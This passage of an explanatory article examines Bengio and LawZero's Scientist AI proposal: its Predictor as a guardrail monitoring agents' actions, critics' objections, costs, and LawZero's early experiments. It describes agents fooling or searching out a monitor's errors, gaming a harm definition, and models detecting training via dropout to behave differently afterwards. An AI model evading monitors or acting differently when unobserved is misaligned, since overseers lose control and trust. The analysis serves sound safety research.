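The mathematical version of this claim is that confident errors become rare among the questions people ask. The remaining errors could still be harmful. If one answer in a million is confidently wrong, a service that answers 100 million questions a day will give 100 such answers daily. The claim also depends on a convergence that Bengio and colleagues assume but do not prove.

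When asked after the 2025 talk which part of the plan was likely to be hardest, Bengio said the meaning of the unobserved statements might drift. For example, "This action is safe" might come to mean "An inspector would call this action safe". Bengio and colleagues argue that a divergent meaning would take more bits to describe and would fit badly with measurements, translations and related claims. But these two meanings differ only when inspectors are wrong, and the training data may include few cases where anyone discovered the mistake. Bengio said he couldn't rule out such drift completely and proposed tests for it.

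Bengio and colleagues accept that some knowledge may never be expressed in words, and that an inner optimiser might use it to distort the answers that matter for safety. They reply that the bound still applies, because such an optimiser would have to produce a coordinated pattern of errors. This response to the unsolved part of ELK repeats the rarity argument, with the same uncertainty about C_bad and R_shell.

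### Guarding other agents

In an April 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, Bengio described LawZero's plans. AI companies already use monitors to check their agents' actions, and the Predictor could improve these monitors by estimating the harm from each proposed action. The formula for the guardrail stays the same, except that "release" becomes "carry out this action" and "withhold" becomes some safe default. In *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, an invited talk at the ICLR machine-learning conference, Bengio also proposed that such monitors reject dangerous inputs or outputs.

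One online critic of the 2025 plan objected that an agent more intelligent than its monitor could probably fool the monitor about the purpose of an action. The agent might not need deception, because it could search for the monitor's mistakes. If the monitor wrongly clears one harmful plan in a million, an agent that tries ten million harmful variants should expect about ten to get through.

Bengio raised this problem in the 80,000 Hours interview and compared it to jailbreaks, prompts that bypass a language model's safety training. One of his remedies is for the Predictor to estimate how reliable each of its answers is and reject any question it can't answer reliably. This would stop many attacks, but an agent that searches for plans the guardrail clears will tend to find cases where the guardrail is both wrong and confident, so the reliability estimates have to stay accurate under the same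 search.

Optimisation also puts pressure on the definition of harm. Bengio and colleagues remark that defining a harmful event well enough to withstand optimisation would arguably solve the whole alignment problem. They say their definition of the harmful event, H, need not be perfect because it affects only the guardrail and their analysis. That is reasonable for a system that answers questions, but less so when an agent is searching for plans that pass the guardrail. Suppose a hospital tells its agent to shorten the waiting list and defines H as the death of a patient on the list. A plan that removes the sickest patients from the list would pass the guardrail, even if they then died.

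### Building an agent from the Predictor

After the guardrail, LawZero plans to build agents from the Predictor itself. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a program could use the Predictor to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, then use the estimates to choose an action. If the program estimates what would happen under an intervention, it avoids the errors of planners that condition on success. The resulting system is an agent that gets its goal from the user and its ability to affect the world from the scaffold.

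Combining the two goals into one probability can still lead to bad choices. Suppose plan A achieves the user's goal with probability 0.9 and is safe in 90% of the cases where it succeeds, while plan B achieves it with probability 0.8 and is safe in 99% of those cases. The joint probabilities are 0.81 for A and about 0.79 for B, so the program chooses A, even though A has a 9% chance of achieving the goal unsafely, compared with 0.8% for B. A separate limit on harm, like the one in the guardrail, would rule out A before the program compared the plans.

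One online critique of the 2025 plan had argued that, if the project succeeded, it would still lead to agentic AI and its failures. If someone asked Scientist AI how to cure cancer, it might answer with steps that included building an agent to do the research. This would not require deception or a hidden goal, because an accurate predictor should recommend an agent if that is the most likely route to a cure. The critique is compatible with the argument that inference supplies no goal, but it shows that a system without goals can make powerful agents easier to build. The guardrail could withhold the answer, provided that the operator kept it on and the Predictor predicted the harm.

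Bengio says that the mathematics behind the Predictor's guarantees can be extended to agents built from it, and that his earlier emphasis on non-agentic systems could have been communicated better. The July 2026 paper doesn't contain this extension. Bengio and colleagues exclude agents built on the Predictor from their guarantee, and warn that training the Predictor on feedback from its own actions would bring back the selection pressure that the design removes. A proof for agents would have to either show how they can learn from their actions without this pressure or cover only agents that don't learn this way.

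### Whether it could compete

Some critics doubt that a safe Predictor would matter if other developers kept building agents. One thinks the Predictor would always lag behind systems that run their own experiments. Another expects a company staffed entirely by superhuman agents to outcompete one that gets superhuman business advice. Bengio and colleagues reply that the scaffold or human researchers can search databases, run simulations and gather evidence for the Predictor. They would allow a learned component to choose which tools to use, as long as its training rewarded better predictions rather than effects on the world.

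This probably preserves much of the usefulness of tools, but the checks require more computation and can interrupt the agent's work. If an agent takes 500 steps to finish a task and considers 20 actions at each step, the guardrail needs 21 harm estimates per step, one for each action and one for the safe default, or 10,500 in total. If each estimate averages over 100 sets of explanations, the task requires more than a million evaluations. If the guardrail also wrongly blocks 1% of safe steps, the agent has only a 0.7% chance of completing all 500 without an interruption. A company might accept the extra computation and interruptions for an agent that runs a power station, but not for one that books flights.

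Money is a more immediate problem. According to Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropists and hoped to reach hundreds of millions with government support. A model on the scale of those built by the leading companies would cost billions. Bengio argues that Scientist AI can reuse most current methods and data and would not have to cost more to train than an ordinary model. But the full design can't start from an existing language model, so someone would have to pay to pretrain a new one.

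Bengio also thinks that learning to explain the truth could make the system more capable than its rivals. Wiblin was sceptical, because companies would then have a strong reason to invest in it. Bengio answered that he had not yet published the mathematics and that the companies were focused on small improvements to keep up with one another. These reasons could explain the companies' lack of interest before July 2026, but they are not evidence that the method works better.

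The approach might also be ready too late. One critic considers it more promising in a world that has already banned superintelligent AI, where developers would have time to work on it carefully. A guardrail would have to do less than a complete replacement for current systems. A company could add it to the agents it already sells, and it would be useful even if it caught only some of the dangerous actions that existing monitors miss.

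### What LawZero has built and measured

The July paper contains no experiments, and it gives requirements for contextualisation but not a complete algorithm. In its introduction to the design, LawZero says the assumptions would benefit from empirical stress-testing.

In late 2026, LawZero's research page listed two papers about Scientist AI and one set of experiments. The experiments used existing language models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families, with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, either by switching off some of the activity or by adding random noise, and then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. All the models identified the sentence easily, often with perfect accuracy. They could also learn from examples in the prompt to distinguish the two kinds of disturbance.

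Developers have used the switching-off method, called dropout, during training, so LawZero's researchers suggest a model might be able to use it as a sign that it is being trained. A planner that behaved well in training and differently afterwards would need such a sign. The experiment therefore supports one of the worries behind Scientist AI, but it doesn't test the proposed solution. The research page lists no trained Predictor and no measurements of a guardrail based on one, though the page is incomplete, since it omits the July paper.

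Bengio and colleagues describe how researchers could try to refute the rarity argument by training many Predictors from different random starting points, grouping them by loss, and searching each group for dangerous ones. If researchers trained 1,000 small Predictors with similar losses and found no dangerous ones, they could conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.3% of such Predictors are dangerous. That would be useful evidence, but far too weak to confirm a figure like 10⁻²⁴⁸. If they found even ten dangerous ones, the claim that training almost never produces them would be false for systems of that kind.
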